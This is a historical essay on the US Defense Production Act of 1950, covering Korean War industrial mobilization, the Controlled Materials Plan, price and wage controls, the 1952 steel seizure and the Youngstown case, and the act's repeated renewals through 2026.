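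Title VII contains the definitions and administrative rules for the rest of the act. It also contains three important powers of its own.

The first is the power to demand information. The president could require reports, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony from anyone, as far as he judged necessary to run or enforce the act. An official first had to define the purpose of the inquiry and check that no other agency already had adequate data. Witnesses could not refuse to answer on the grounds that they might incriminate themselves. An individual who raised that objection received immunity from prosecution over the matters he had to disclose, but a company did not.

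Truman used the act's information power almost immediately, ordering businesses on 9 September to keep their records of prices and costs from the month before the war. Congress let this power continue for two years after the rest of the act ended. It also set a maximum fine of $10,000 for leaking confidential information, ten times the fine for withholding information.

The second power concerns *voluntary agreements*. Antitrust law normally stops competitors from dividing up markets or fixing output together, but in a mobilization the government may want rival companies to share designs, pool scarce parts or split up a large order. Title VII made this possible in several steps:

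1. The president or his delegate consults the companies and approves an agreement or program.
2. He asks them to take particular actions under it and finds that these serve the public interest by contributing to national defense.
3. The attorney general and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission receive a copy of the request, and the government publishes it unless that would endanger national security.
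4. The antitrust laws then do not apply to the actions he requested. If he withdraws the request, the companies lose this protection for anything they do afterward.

The protection was therefore fairly narrow. Two engine makers that shared designs at the government's request were safe, but they could still face an antitrust case if they used the same meetings to fix civilian engine prices on their own initiative. The president could delegate the power to grant this protection only to officials in Senate-confirmed posts, who needed the attorney general's approval for each request. Congress also told the attorney general to report on whether the act was helping monopolies or hurting small businesses.

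The third power let the president recruit people "of outstanding experience and ability" from business without paying them a salary. Title VII allowed him to exempt them from several conflict-of-interest laws, including one that barred officials from taking outside pay for government work. A steel executive could therefore stay on his company's payroll while helping to decide who got steel. The government needed such people because few of its own staff knew how the industries worked, but the arrangement risked favoritism. Congress made it a crime for them to use confidential information to speculate on commodity exchanges, a much narrower protection than the laws it let the president waive. The 1950 act provided only for hiring these executives. Congress added a standing reserve of them later, although Bell and the Congressional Research Service both describe it as part of the original act.

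Congress also exempted most decisions under the act from ordinary administrative procedure. Agencies had to state that they had consulted industry before issuing a rule, or explain why they could not, but the rule remained valid even if the statement was false. Congress created a joint committee of ten members, with a budget of $50,000 a year, to oversee how the act was carried out.

### Where priority ends and requisition begins

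Suppose a kitchenware company owns a large stamping press that the Army wants to use for tank parts. If the Army places a rated order for the parts, it is using Title I. The company keeps the press, runs it with its own workers and is paid for the parts. If the Army wants to move the press to Cleveland and the company will not sell or lease it, the Army needs Title II, which requires three findings and payment for the press.

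Suppose the Army instead leaves the press where it is but places a rated order large enough to keep it busy for two years. The company cannot use the press to make pots and pans during that time, and may have lost its civilian customers by the end. For the owner, this is very close to a requisition of the press's use, which Title II also covered. But the act still treats it as a priority order, because the government has bought work from the company rather than taken over the machine. The president therefore does not have to show that the need is urgent or that he has tried other methods. The company is paid for the parts, but the act gives it nothing for any civilian business it loses.

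If the company refuses the order, the government can prosecute it under Title I or ask a court to make it comply, but Title I does not let the Army send in its own crew to run the press. The government would have to requisition the press or its use to do that. An official who could get the parts either way had good reason to choose the priority order, which was quicker and usually cheaper.

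## How industry was directed from 1950 to 1953

Truman delegated most of the Defense Production Act's powers the day after he signed it. His *Executive Order 10161* of 9 September 1950 (Truman Library) divided the priorities and allocations powers among four officials. The secretary of the interior got fuel and electric power, the secretary of agriculture got food, and a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission got railroads, trucks and ports. The secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, got everything else, including steel, copper and aluminum. Two days later Sawyer created the National Production Authority to exercise his share of the powers.

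The government was using the act to direct industry before December 1950, when Bell and Crane say Truman first implemented it. The National Production Authority published its priority rules in early October, and in late 1950 *Time* reported that it had been limiting civilian use of scarce materials "for some time". The agency had just ordered a 15 percent cut in nondefense copper for January and February 1951, and a 20 percent cut for March. Carmakers expected to lose a tenth of their output because they had no practical substitute for copper in radiators.

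The government did delay general price and wage controls. Truman's September order set up an Economic Stabilization Agency with a price director and a nine-member wage board, but for months the agency relied mostly on appeals for restraint. Bell's longer study of the act is more accurate in saying that Truman held back its full powers until China intervened.

### Wilson and the agencies under him

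At first Symington, the chairman of the National Security Resources Board, coordinated mobilization. He could settle disputes between agencies but needed Truman's approval to issue a directive. *Executive Order 10193* (Truman, 1950) replaced this arrangement on 16 December with an Office of Defense Mobilization, whose director could "direct, control, and coordinate all mobilization activities" and issue directives that every department had to carry out.

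The director was Charles E. Wilson, who left a $275,000 job as president of General Electric for one that paid $22,500. He had been executive vice chairman of the War Production Board from 1942 to 1944, so he had seen the trouble an industrial chief had when the armed services could ignore him.

In January 1951 Truman added a Defense Production Administration under Wilson. The Truman Library's *Establishing the Defense Production Administration* shows that the agency took over priorities, allocations and requisition for nearly everything except food. It decided what the country should produce and left the daily work to the National Production Authority and the older departments. Bell and Crane say it oversaw all 19 mobilization agencies, but the order creating it gave it no authority over prices or wages.

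| Agency | Created | Answered to | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Defense Mobilization | December 1950 | The president | Ran the whole program |
| Defense Production Administration | January 1951 | Office of Defense Mobilization | Set production programs, divided scarce materials, approved tax write-offs |
| National Production Authority | September 1950 | Secretary of commerce, and the Defense Production Administration on production | Wrote and enforced orders to companies |
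| Defense Materials Procurement Agency | August 1951 | Office of Defense Mobilization | Bought metals and minerals |
| Economic Stabilization Agency | September 1950 | Office of Defense Mobilization, from December 1950 | Made price and wage policy |
| Office of Price Stabilization | September 1950, as a director's post | Economic Stabilization Agency | Set price ceilings |
| Wage Stabilization Board | September 1950 | Economic Stabilization Agency | Recommended limits on wages |

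The table omits the Defense Department because Wilson's staff chose not to second-guess it. Under the policy his office described in a 1952 summary, which the State Department later published, the Defense Department determined what the military needed and the mobilization agencies found the materials. If military demands threatened serious harm to essential industry, the president would decide which side had to cut back.

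### The mobilization base

The same summary lists Wilson's four goals: enough weapons for American forces and their allies, reserve factories for a full-scale war, more basic industry such as steel and power, and a healthy civilian economy. The reserve factories and added basic industry together made up the *mobilization base*.

The Air Force's plans show how much spare capacity this meant. At the peak of the current program, factories would produce 21 million pounds of airframes a month, but the Air Force calculated that a world war would require 86 million. To cover the difference, it planned to run plants one shift a day and switch to three if war came, instead of stockpiling aircraft. It also wanted more than 45 additional plants, some of which would make civilian goods in the meantime.

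Reserve factories were much cheaper than reserve weapons. In January 1953, a committee under Harold Vance, a former president of the carmaker Studebaker, estimated that spending $500 million in advance on slow-to-make aircraft tools would add about $18 billion to output over the first two years of a war (Vawter, *Industrial Mobilization*, National Defense University, 1983). Stored weapons also went out of date much faster than the machines that made them.

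Truman and Wilson also had to decide how much to restrict civilian consumption during the buildup. In February 1951 the National Security Resources Board asked how the government could justify leaving copper and steel to an "already lush civilian economy" while soldiers were fighting. It argued that the country could double its defense effort and still live better than before the Second World War. Wilson's office agreed that doubling was possible but thought it would be a mistake, according to *Memorandum for the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (Lay, 1951).

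Its main reason was that Truman had ordered a program that would last for years, and factories could not hold wartime peaks for that long unless a total war came. Materials were also short. Building steel mills took steel, and buyers already wanted twice as much of some steel products as the mills could supply, so starting more plants would delay those under way. Wilson's office therefore proposed to raise national output from about $275 billion to $325 billion a year and take the $50 billion for defense out of the growth. It called the result "a guns and butter economy", but still expected to cut production of cars, appliances and other durable goods by 30 to 40 percent by the end of 1951.

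This was a choice. In 1952 Wilson's former office acknowledged that the economy could support a larger program if the military wanted one and the public would pay for it. *Time*'s *Mobilization* (1951) complained that the government had set production at roughly half speed and that the country would not be ready for a major war even in 1953. The president of General Motors, a different Charles E. Wilson, objected instead to emergency measures. *Time* quoted him calling them "exorbitant in cost" and asking for a permanent defense program that could last for generations.

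### The Controlled Materials Plan

Running two economies side by side made it much harder to allocate metal, because officials could not tell from priority ratings whether the mills had enough steel for everything the government had approved. The Second World War system for checking this had lapsed. The US Army War College's *U.S. Readiness* reports that Washington had no information on available critical materials when the Korean War began.

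Officials first tried to direct industry with priority ratings and cuts to civilian use. Dorn (2024) finds in *Red gold*, a study of copper, that these lighter measures quickly proved inadequate and all but forced planners to bring back the Controlled Materials Plan of 1942. The revived plan started on 1 July 1951, a year after the invasion, and covered steel, copper and aluminum. Nearly every weapon and machine contains at least one of these metals, so the officials who allocated them also controlled most of what factories could make.

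The plan worked by calendar quarter. This example uses invented quantities and follows steel only.

1. **Agencies state their needs.** Manufacturers report how much metal their products take. The Defense Department adds up its contractors' figures and asks for 400 tons. Agencies representing new factories and power plants ask for 350 tons, those for railroads and farm machinery ask for 250, and those for consumer goods ask for 400. The requests come to 1,400 tons.
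2. **Officials estimate supply.** The National Production Authority expects the mills to ship 1,000 tons.
3. **The Defense Production Administration makes the cuts.** It gives the Defense Department all 400 tons. New factories and power plants get 280, railroads and farm machinery 180, and consumer goods 140.
4. **Agencies allot metal to their main contractors.** The Army receives 200 of the Defense Department's 400 tons. A tank takes 25 tons, so the Army orders eight and allots the 200 tons to the company that builds them.
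5. **Contractors pass allotments down.** The tank company keeps 120 tons for its own work. It passes 48 to the engine maker and 32 to the company that makes the tracks. It cannot pass on more than it received.
6. **The mills fill the orders.** Each company orders steel against its allotment. The mills receive no more than 1,000 tons of authorized orders, so they can fill all of them.

The system also kept allotments of the three metals in proportion. If the Army had enough copper for only six of its eight tanks, it could return the 50 tons of steel meant for the other two for someone else to use. Under priority ratings alone, the tank company might have bought and stored all the steel it could.

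Small users could follow a simpler procedure. *Physics Today*'s *NPA Priority Aid for Labs* (1951) describes a rule that let research laboratories certify their own needs, up to five tons of carbon steel and 300 pounds of stainless steel per quarter.

The plan initially excluded makers of consumer goods. *Time* wrote that they would be "left to scramble for the metals that are left over". They could not compete with defense companies for metal, according to Bell, so Wilson extended the plan to them. He had wanted to disturb civilian industry as little as possible, but within months his agencies were deciding how much metal went into refrigerators. He had to do this because metal was too scarce for the government to guarantee it to some users without limiting the rest.

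The plan could not control foreign mines. Early in 1951 the United States and other countries set up an International Materials Conference, whose committees recommended how to share copper, zinc, nickel, tungsten and several other materials. Wilson's office credited the conference with helping to prevent runaway prices, and noted that the American shares closely matched what the United States had bought for itself in 1948–1950. Dorn, however, finds that American planners never secured a strong international control system for copper.

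By the spring of 1952 the metal shortage was easing. The Office of Defense Mobilization planned to drop most limits on civilian demand but keep the system of controls on standby.

### How the government paid companies to expand

Allotments could only divide the existing supply. To increase it, the government relied mostly on a tax break called *accelerated amortization*, which let a company deduct the cost of a new plant from its taxable profits over five years.

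Suppose a plant costs $10 million and would last 20 years. Under ordinary rules, the company deducts $500,000 a year. With the tax break, it deducts $2 million a year for five years and nothing after that. At a tax rate of 50 percent, it pays $750,000 less tax in each of the first five years and $250,000 more in each of the next 15. The total tax is the same, so the government has in effect made an interest-free loan of $3.75 million. The company gains more if tax rates fall later, as many executives expected them to.

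This tax break came from the Revenue Act of 1950, which Truman signed two weeks after the Defense Production Act, although the 1952 summary traces it to the earlier law. Companies rushed to apply. Vawter reports that officials had approved 3,328 applications worth $6.3 billion by August 1951, and that they then stopped taking new ones for 60 days because they could not tell which plants served defense. From 1952 they judged applications against expansion goals for each industry. They eventually set 229 goals and approved $23.1 billion in fast write-offs.

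Loans were a much smaller tool. By January 1953 the government had made about 225 direct loans, worth over $300 million, and had guaranteed $2.1 billion in bank loans. It used purchase contracts mainly for mining, promising to buy a mine's output at a minimum price if nobody else would pay more. In August 1951, *Executive Order 10281* (Truman, 1951) created a separate agency to handle these purchases.

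The government often gave large projects several kinds of help. To get new copper mines opened, it guaranteed to buy their entire output for several years, allowed fast tax write-offs on about 75 percent of the cost, and lent several million dollars. One government loan, for a $94 million copper and molybdenum project in Arizona, paid for a mill, a smelter, a power plant, rail connections and a town site.

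### The machine-tool backlog

These new plants could not make weapons without machine tools, the lathes, presses and milling machines that shape metal parts. Bell writes that by the summer of 1951 toolmakers had a 22-month backlog of orders.

The government had helped cause the shortage. After 1945 it sold off its surplus tools, which left toolmakers with few customers. New orders stayed below 15 percent of their 1942 peak for five years, and some firms left the business. In 1950 orders jumped to six times their level a year earlier. The remaining firms lacked the money to expand, and they resisted government work because the new price ceilings limited what they could charge.

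The National Production Authority's most effective measure was the *pool order*. The government ordered about 87,000 standard tools, worth some $1.2 billion, before it knew who would use them, and promised to buy any that toolmakers could not sell. Toolmakers could then hire workers and order castings without risking being left with unsold machines. By 1958 industry had bought all but 400 of the tools, so the guarantee cost the government very little.

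The government also leased 2,375 tools to the toolmakers, kept many of their workers out of the draft, and banned most tool sales to civilian industry. It lifted the ban in July 1952. By October orders were falling, and officials had begun to worry about how to keep the toolmakers in business.

### The price and wage freeze

Companies were also raising their prices. After the invasion, and again when China entered the war, shoppers and businesses stocked up on goods they expected to run short. On 26 January 1951 the Economic Stabilization Agency froze wages and most prices. Sellers could charge no more than their highest price from roughly the previous five weeks.

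Officials then adjusted the frozen prices industry by industry. Under their main rule, an industry could raise its price ceilings only if its profits as a share of net worth fell below 85 percent of their level in the three best years from 1946 to 1949. Few industries qualified during the boom. The rule later blocked the steelmakers' request for a large increase, which contributed to the steel dispute of 1952.

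Wages caused trouble much sooner. Labor members quit the wage board in February 1951 over its limit on raises, and union leaders then withdrew from all the mobilization agencies. They returned at the end of April, after Truman doubled the board to 18 members and let it take up labor disputes.

There was almost certainly no two-month steelworkers' strike in early 1951, although Bell and Crane describe one. The steel contracts ran until the end of that year, as Bell himself notes, and the mills produced a record 105 million tons of steel in 1951, which they could hardly have done after losing two months. The union boycott of the agencies lasted about two months, which may explain the mistake.

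Inflation slowed sharply after the freeze. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index rose almost 7 percent between June 1950 and January 1951 and then less than 5 percent over the next two years. Wholesale prices fell steadily from March 1951 to April 1952.

The controls probably deserve only part of the credit. Many goods were soon selling below their ceilings, and by the spring of 1952 officials were preparing to suspend ceilings that no longer had any effect. Households had already stocked up, Congress had raised taxes, and from March 1951 the Federal Reserve was free to let interest rates rise. The freeze most likely helped by ending the rush to buy before prices went up and by holding down the price of metals, for which demand stayed strong.

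### What the program produced

The program started slowly. In July 1951 Wilson admitted that it was 20 percent behind schedule, and 17 of 64 key military items had been late in the first quarter of the year (*Time*). Electronics held up production most, especially bomb sights and aiming equipment for guns. Critics asked why factories were still making so many television sets, but television plants could not easily switch to military electronics. In the first year of the war, American troops fought largely with weapons and ammunition left over from 1945.

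By 1953 output was much higher. In the table, the 1950 figures and the goals for steel, aluminum and aircraft come from Vawter, and the figures for military deliveries come from Bell. The later steel and aluminum figures are standard industry and government statistics.

| Measure | 1950 | Later level | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel capacity, million tons a year | 100 | 124 (January 1954) | 120 by 1954 |
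| Aluminum, million tons a year | 0.75 (capacity) | 1.46 (output, 1954) | 1.5, later 1.7 (capacity) |
| Military aircraft a month | under 270 | almost 1,000 (January 1953) | about 1,200 in 1953–1954 |
| Military deliveries, $ billion a quarter | about 1.3 | 8 (spring 1952) | 10.5 in 1953 |

Vawter also gives a goal of enough capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year, most of it intended for a war that did not happen. In early 1953, factories were building aircraft at about a quarter of that rate.

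Civilians gave up fairly little. Wilson expected carmakers to build 5 million cars in 1951, down from 6.6 million in 1950, and expected the output of radios and refrigerators to hardly change (*Time*). Total consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, was slightly lower in 1951 than in 1950, and weaker demand rather than shortages caused part of that dip.

It is harder to say how much of the new industrial capacity the government caused. Private companies paid for most of it, and they had been expanding since 1945. Even the Office of Defense Mobilization thought companies' confidence in future business had mattered at least as much as tax breaks and military orders. Government help probably made the most difference where private investors saw too much risk, as in copper mines or the giant presses that Congress funded for shaping aircraft parts. A steelmaker with a full order book might have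 built a new furnace without that help.

The government then had to keep the reserve capacity ready, and this went badly almost at once. On the Vance committee's advice, Congress appropriated $250 million for a reserve of machine tools for fiscal 1954, and the armed services spent none of it. The next year they had $100 million available. The Army and Navy used $15.4 million, and the Air Force returned the other $84.6 million.

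## The steel seizure and the end of wage and price controls

In April 1952 Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court made him give them back. Over the next 13 months, the government's powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, and limit credit ended, but the national emergency that Truman had proclaimed in December 1950 continued.

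### Emergency power and the proclamation of 1950

An *emergency power* is one that a government may use only in a crisis, or that it claims because of one. Congress can give an American president such a power by statute, sometimes one he can't use until a war starts or he proclaims an emergency. He can also claim that the Constitution gives him the power, whether or not Congress has acted. A statute usually sets out what the government may do to a company and what compensation it must pay, but when the president relies on the Constitution alone, both questions stay open until a court answers them.

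Congress had passed many statutes granting emergency or wartime powers that lay dormant. Justice Robert Jackson noted in his opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court's steel seizure case, that in 1939 the attorney general had counted 99 such grants.

On 16 December 1950, Truman declared a national emergency, which activated laws that applied only in an emergency. His *Proclaiming the Existence of a National Emergency* is mostly an appeal to farmers, workers and businessmen to produce more and make sacrifices, and it does not name any of the powers it activated. In *President Proclaims a National Emergency*, the New York Times reporter Anthony Leviero wrote that it revived scores of powers, most of them minor. The more important ones let the government take back airfields and factories it had built during the Second World War.

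Truman's 1950 proclamation of a national emergency added little to his control of industry because the Defense Production Act did not require an emergency. The proclamation mattered more after April 1952, when Truman ended the emergencies that Roosevelt had proclaimed in 1939 and 1941 but expressly kept his own in force. Laws that applied only during an emergency then depended mainly on his proclamation.

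### The wage dispute and the seizure

The steelworkers' contracts ran out on 31 December 1951. Their union wanted a raise because its members had gone a year without one while prices and other workers' wages rose. The companies offered no changes. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, and the union put off its strike while the board investigated.

On 20 March 1952 the board recommended a raise averaging 13¼ cents an hour that year, with another 2½ cents the following January if the union signed an 18-month contract. The union accepted these terms as a basis for settlement. The companies said they would settle only if the government let them raise steel prices by far more than its rules allowed.

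On the evening of 8 April, hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman (1952), in his *Radio and Television Address to the American People*, put almost all the blame on the companies. He said they were making about $19.50 on each ton of steel, compared with a little over $11 in the three years before the war. The board's terms would cost them $4 or $5 a ton, and the price law already entitled them to raise prices by almost $3. They were asking for $12. Truman called this "about the most outrageous thing I ever heard of". (His profit figures were before tax, which he did not mention.)

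Earlier that day Truman had signed an order directing Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take over the mills of 87 companies. Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them as managers for the United States, and the companies could still pay dividends. But Sawyer could now set wages and working conditions, so the government could have given the workers a raise without the owners' consent.

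### Why Truman did not use the statutes

Truman's order relied on "the Constitution and laws of the United States" without naming a law. He had several to choose from.

Many people expected Truman to use the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which let the president appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days. Truman objected that the mills would be shut for the week or two the board needed to report, and that the union had already voluntarily waited 99 days. But he could have appointed the board in late March, when the companies rejected the proposed settlement, which weakens his first objection. He also disliked the law, which a Republican Congress had passed over his veto and which, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, people saw as anti-labor.

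Title II of the Defense Production Act allowed requisition, but the government had to condemn land and buildings through ordinary court proceedings, which its lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The Selective Service Act of 1948 offered a quicker route. It let the president seize a plant that refused or failed to fill a government order by a set date, as a mill on strike would have. But the government would first have had to order steel directly from the mills, and most defense steel went to its contractors.

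Truman could also have asked Congress for a new law before acting. He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again 12 days later, but Congress did nothing.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The steel companies sued. A district judge ruled for them on 30 April, an appeals court suspended his order the same day, and the Supreme Court heard the case within two weeks. On 2 June it ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

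Justice Hugo Black wrote in the majority opinion that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the seizure statutes. When Congress wrote the Taft-Hartley Act, it had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes.

On the constitutional question, Black held that the president's command of the armed forces did not let him take private property at home to settle a labor dispute. The president's duty to carry out the laws did not justify the seizure either, because in Black's view Truman had made his own policy, which is the job of Congress. Earlier presidents had seized companies without a statute, but Black thought this could not take away Congress's lawmaking power. He had no doubt that Congress could authorize taking private property for public use.

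Jackson agreed with the result but thought presidential power depended on what Congress had done. He described three situations, and the table compares his and Black's views of a seizure in each.

| What Congress has done | Black | Jackson |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a statute that permits the seizure | Lawful if the president follows the statute | Very likely lawful, because the president has his own powers plus those Congress gave him |
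| Neither granted nor denied the power | Unlawful, because the president would be making law | Uncertain. This is a "zone of twilight" where the outcome depends on events |
| Ruled the seizure out, openly or by implication | Unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful, unless the Constitution puts the matter beyond the control of Congress |

The two justices therefore disagreed only about seizures on which Congress had been silent. Jackson did not think Congress had been silent about steel, because it had set out procedures in the Taft-Hartley, Defense Production and Selective Service acts. Truman had followed none of them for the seizure, so Jackson considered the president's power to be "at its lowest ebb".

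Other justices in the majority also left presidents more room to act than Black did. Felix Frankfurter declined to judge a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Harold Burton left open the case of an imminent invasion or attack. Tom Clark believed the Constitution gave presidents extensive authority in a grave emergency if Congress had laid down no procedure. Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two colleagues would have upheld the seizure as a temporary step to protect defense programs that Congress had approved. Seven of the nine justices thus accepted that a seizure without a statute might sometimes be lawful. Judges and presidents still cite Jackson's categories more than Black's stricter rule.

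Jackson's opinion is also the most relevant to a limited war. The government had argued that Truman had more power to seize the mills because he had sent troops to Korea on his own authority and they needed steel. Jackson found no doctrine "more sinister and alarming" than one that let a president gain control over the country's internal affairs by sending its forces abroad. He also warned that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers", because the Supreme Court could not protect Congress's role if Congress failed to act.

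The steelworkers walked out after the ruling and stayed out for 53 days. Truman asked Congress for a law allowing seizure, but it refused and urged him to use Taft-Hartley, which he would not do. The strike ended in late July on roughly the terms the union had wanted, and the companies got a price increase of a little over $5 a ton. Defense production continued despite Truman's warning that a prolonged shutdown would halt it, though steel output fell by about 11 percent in 1952.

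### Congress weakens the controls

While Truman was claiming a power that Congress had not given him, Congress was cutting back the price controls in the Defense Production Act, mainly when the act came up for renewal.

In April 1951 Truman asked Congress to strengthen the Defense Production Act. On 30 July, a day before all the act's powers would have expired, Congress sent him a bill that weakened it. He said in a statement (Truman Library, 1951) that he would have vetoed the price provisions if they had come on their own. But a veto would also have ended his power to put defense orders first and allocate materials, which Congress had left almost unchanged.

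Truman objected most strongly to three amendments:

- **The Capehart amendment.** Homer Capehart, a Republican senator from Indiana, wanted manufacturers to be able to pass on cost increases since the start of the war. According to *Time*'s *Ceiling Raiser*, the order carrying this out allowed about 125,000 manufacturers, a quarter of the national total, to add these costs to their ceilings.
- **The Herlong amendment.** Sydney Herlong, a Florida Democrat, secured wholesalers and retailers the same percentage markups they had charged before the war. If a shop added 50 percent to a coat that cost it $20, it charged $30. If its cost rose to $24, it could now charge $36, so the customer paid $6 more because of a $4 increase.
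- **The Butler-Hope amendment.** Two Republicans from cattle states, Hugh Butler of Nebraska and Clifford Hope of Kansas, ended the quotas that shared out livestock among slaughterhouses. Truman thought this would bring back the black market in meat.

In an August 1951 message to Congress (Truman Library, 1951), Truman warned that the amendments might cost consumers "billions and billions of dollars". Congress did not repeal them. His warning proved too pessimistic, since inflation stayed low, but probably only because demand was weak.

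The 1952 renewal weakened the controls further. In his signing statement (Truman Library, 1952), Truman complained that the bill had been "the target of every favorseeking lobby" in an election year. It exempted all fruit and vegetables from price control, which he said made up a fifth of household spending on food. It ended rent control outside critical defense areas unless local governments asked to keep it. It also ended the government's power to control consumer credit and required it to suspend its limits on home loans if housebuilding fell below an annual rate of 1.2 million, a level the country had exceeded only once.

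Congress also barred the Wage Stabilization Board from recommending settlements in labor disputes. The House had rejected a similar proposal in 1951, so the steel dispute probably changed some votes. Congress again left the powers over production almost unchanged.

### Eisenhower ends wage and price controls

Dwight D. Eisenhower became president on 20 January 1953. Some Republicans wanted him to lift wage, price and rent controls at once. The Charlotte News reported that Senator John Bricker of Ohio hoped he would suspend them on his first day.

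On 2 February, two weeks after taking office, Eisenhower said in his *State of the Union Address* (Eisenhower, 1953) that he would not ask Congress to renew wage and price controls when they expired on 30 April. He argued that they treated the symptoms of inflation rather than its causes and had not kept down the cost of living. That criticism was too harsh, given how little prices had risen since the freeze. He gave a better reason four days later in *Executive Order 10434* (Eisenhower, 1953), which suspended all wage controls on the grounds that supply and demand were "approaching a practicable balance". He still wanted to keep priority for defense orders and some control over scarce materials.

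The price office lifted ceilings on meat, furniture, clothing and many other goods the same day. According to *Time*'s *The New Freedom*, the government also moved to dismiss 1,700 wage-control staff and planned to abolish another 6,000 jobs. In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1953) said cattle producers had "earnestly requested" the end of beef controls. Beef prices had been falling for two years, so removing the ceilings helped producers less than removing the strict grading rules that came with them.

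The last price ceilings were gone by mid-March. Sulfur rose by $4 a ton and coffee by 4 cents a pound, but *Time* found few other increases.

Capehart then changed sides and proposed stand-by controls on prices, wages and rents, which delighted liberals who had attacked him since 1951. *Time* reported that the National Association of Manufacturers and Senator Taft, usually his allies, opposed the bill. Eisenhower said he would accept stand-by powers in general terms but would not request them, and Congress left them out when it renewed the act in June.

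Congress' *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* (1953) extended Titles I, III and VII to 30 June 1955 and confirmed the end of the other four:

| Power | Expired | Who pressed for the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Price and wage controls (Title IV) | 30 April 1953 | Manufacturers, distributors and cattle producers sought relief from price ceilings. Bricker and Eisenhower wanted both price and wage controls gone |
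| Settlement of labor disputes (Title V) | 30 April 1953 | Congress, which had removed the wage board's role in 1952 |
| Credit controls (Title VI) | 30 June 1953 | Congress, which had gutted them in 1952. Home builders and shops selling on credit stood to gain |
| Requisition (Title II) | 30 June 1953 | No prominent campaign. Eisenhower left it off his February list of controls to keep |

Congress also narrowed Title I. The president could now use it to control the general distribution of a material among civilians only if he found that the material was scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would cause real hardship in the civilian market.

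The government kept some of its power to coerce companies. It could still make them accept defense orders, and the Selective Service Act still lets it seize a plant that fails to fill one. But it gave up its general power to requisition property and its control over prices and wages. Price and wage controls ended while American troops were still fighting in Korea.

The controls could end while the emergency continued, because Congress had given the titles that authorized them their own expiry dates. On 7 April 1953, a few weeks after the last price ceilings were lifted, *Executive Order 10443* (Eisenhower, 1953) cited Truman's emergency proclamation to suspend the eight-hour limit on the working day for laborers and mechanics on atomic energy projects. Presidents could use the emergency for such purposes for another quarter of a century.

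## What became permanent: law, agencies, money and practice

The national emergency Truman declared in December 1950 stayed in force until 1978, and the Defense Production Act is still law in December 2026. Those dates alone don't show how much of the Korean mobilization lasted, because a power can remain law long after officials stop using it.

"Permanent" can mean at least four things. A power is permanent in law if it has no end date or if Congress keeps extending it. An agency is permanent if it or a recognizable successor still does the same work. Spending is permanent if it never falls back to its old level, and a practice is permanent if officials routinely go on using a power. Measures are often permanent in one sense but not another. For example, the Defense Production Act still provides for a reserve of business executives who would join the government in an emergency, but the reserve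 has had no active units for years.

The Korean War created some of these items and revived others from the Second World War. Decades later, Congress added a few more, which are weak evidence of what a limited war leaves behind.

### Seventy-six years of temporary law

Congress has never made the whole Defense Production Act permanent. Since 1950 it has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). That count is probably out of date, because Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, gave a House subcommittee the same number in June 2025, and Congress has extended the act three times since. Some extensions last only a few months, while those of 2014 and 2018 ran for five and six years.

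The Defense Production Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years. The longer gap ran from October 1990 to August 1991, so the United States fought the Gulf War without it. This made little difference to the armed forces, because in January 1991 President George H. W. Bush told agencies to put military orders first under other laws, including the Selective Service Act that Truman had declined to use against the steel mills. Congress later renewed the Defense Production Act retroactively to cover the gap.

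The second lapse began on 1 October 2025, when Congress failed to pass a budget and much of the government shut down. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) dates the law that reopened the government to 12 November. That law ended the lapse by extending the act to 30 January 2026, and the annual defense policy law then extended it to 30 September.

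The act now expires on 11 December 2026, under a one-sentence extension in a stopgap funding bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House passed the bill by 370 votes to 48, according to a summary by the trade association ASA (*Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*). President Donald Trump signed it on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

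The date had not changed by 3 December. That day the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward passing another stopgap budget together with the annual defense bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Negotiators were still working on the text. Congress used these two kinds of bill for its last three extensions, so another extension is likely, but a third lapse is possible.

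### Fewer powers, wider purposes

Congress never revived the four titles that lapsed in 1953. When President Richard Nixon froze wages and prices in 1971, he used a separate 1970 law, which expired in 1974.

Congress has broadened the purposes of the Defense Production Act since 1950, when "national defense" covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, other agencies substantially concerned with defense, and military aid to allies. Congress classed energy as a strategic material in 1980. It added disaster preparation to the definition of national defense in 1994, the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Critical infrastructure includes power grids, banks, hospitals and communications networks.

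Presidents of both parties have used this. The law professor Dan Farber points out in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026) that the act even treats renewable energy as a defense concern. The Trump administration has favored fossil fuels, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that some of the money was going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

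A president in 2026 can use the Defense Production Act for many more purposes than Truman could, but has fewer powers under it. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the act's history as a change from a "limited wartime tool" to a general-purpose instrument of presidential intervention. He is right about the purposes, but "limited" is a poor description of the original act, which let Truman cap the price of most goods and requisition factories.

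### The sections that never expire

Four sections of the act have no end date, so they stayed in force during the 2025 lapse:

- **Wage and price controls (section 104).** This section forbids anyone to read the act as allowing wage or price controls unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution. It also limits the use of Title I for chemical and biological weapons. The permanent rule on price controls is therefore a restriction on the president.
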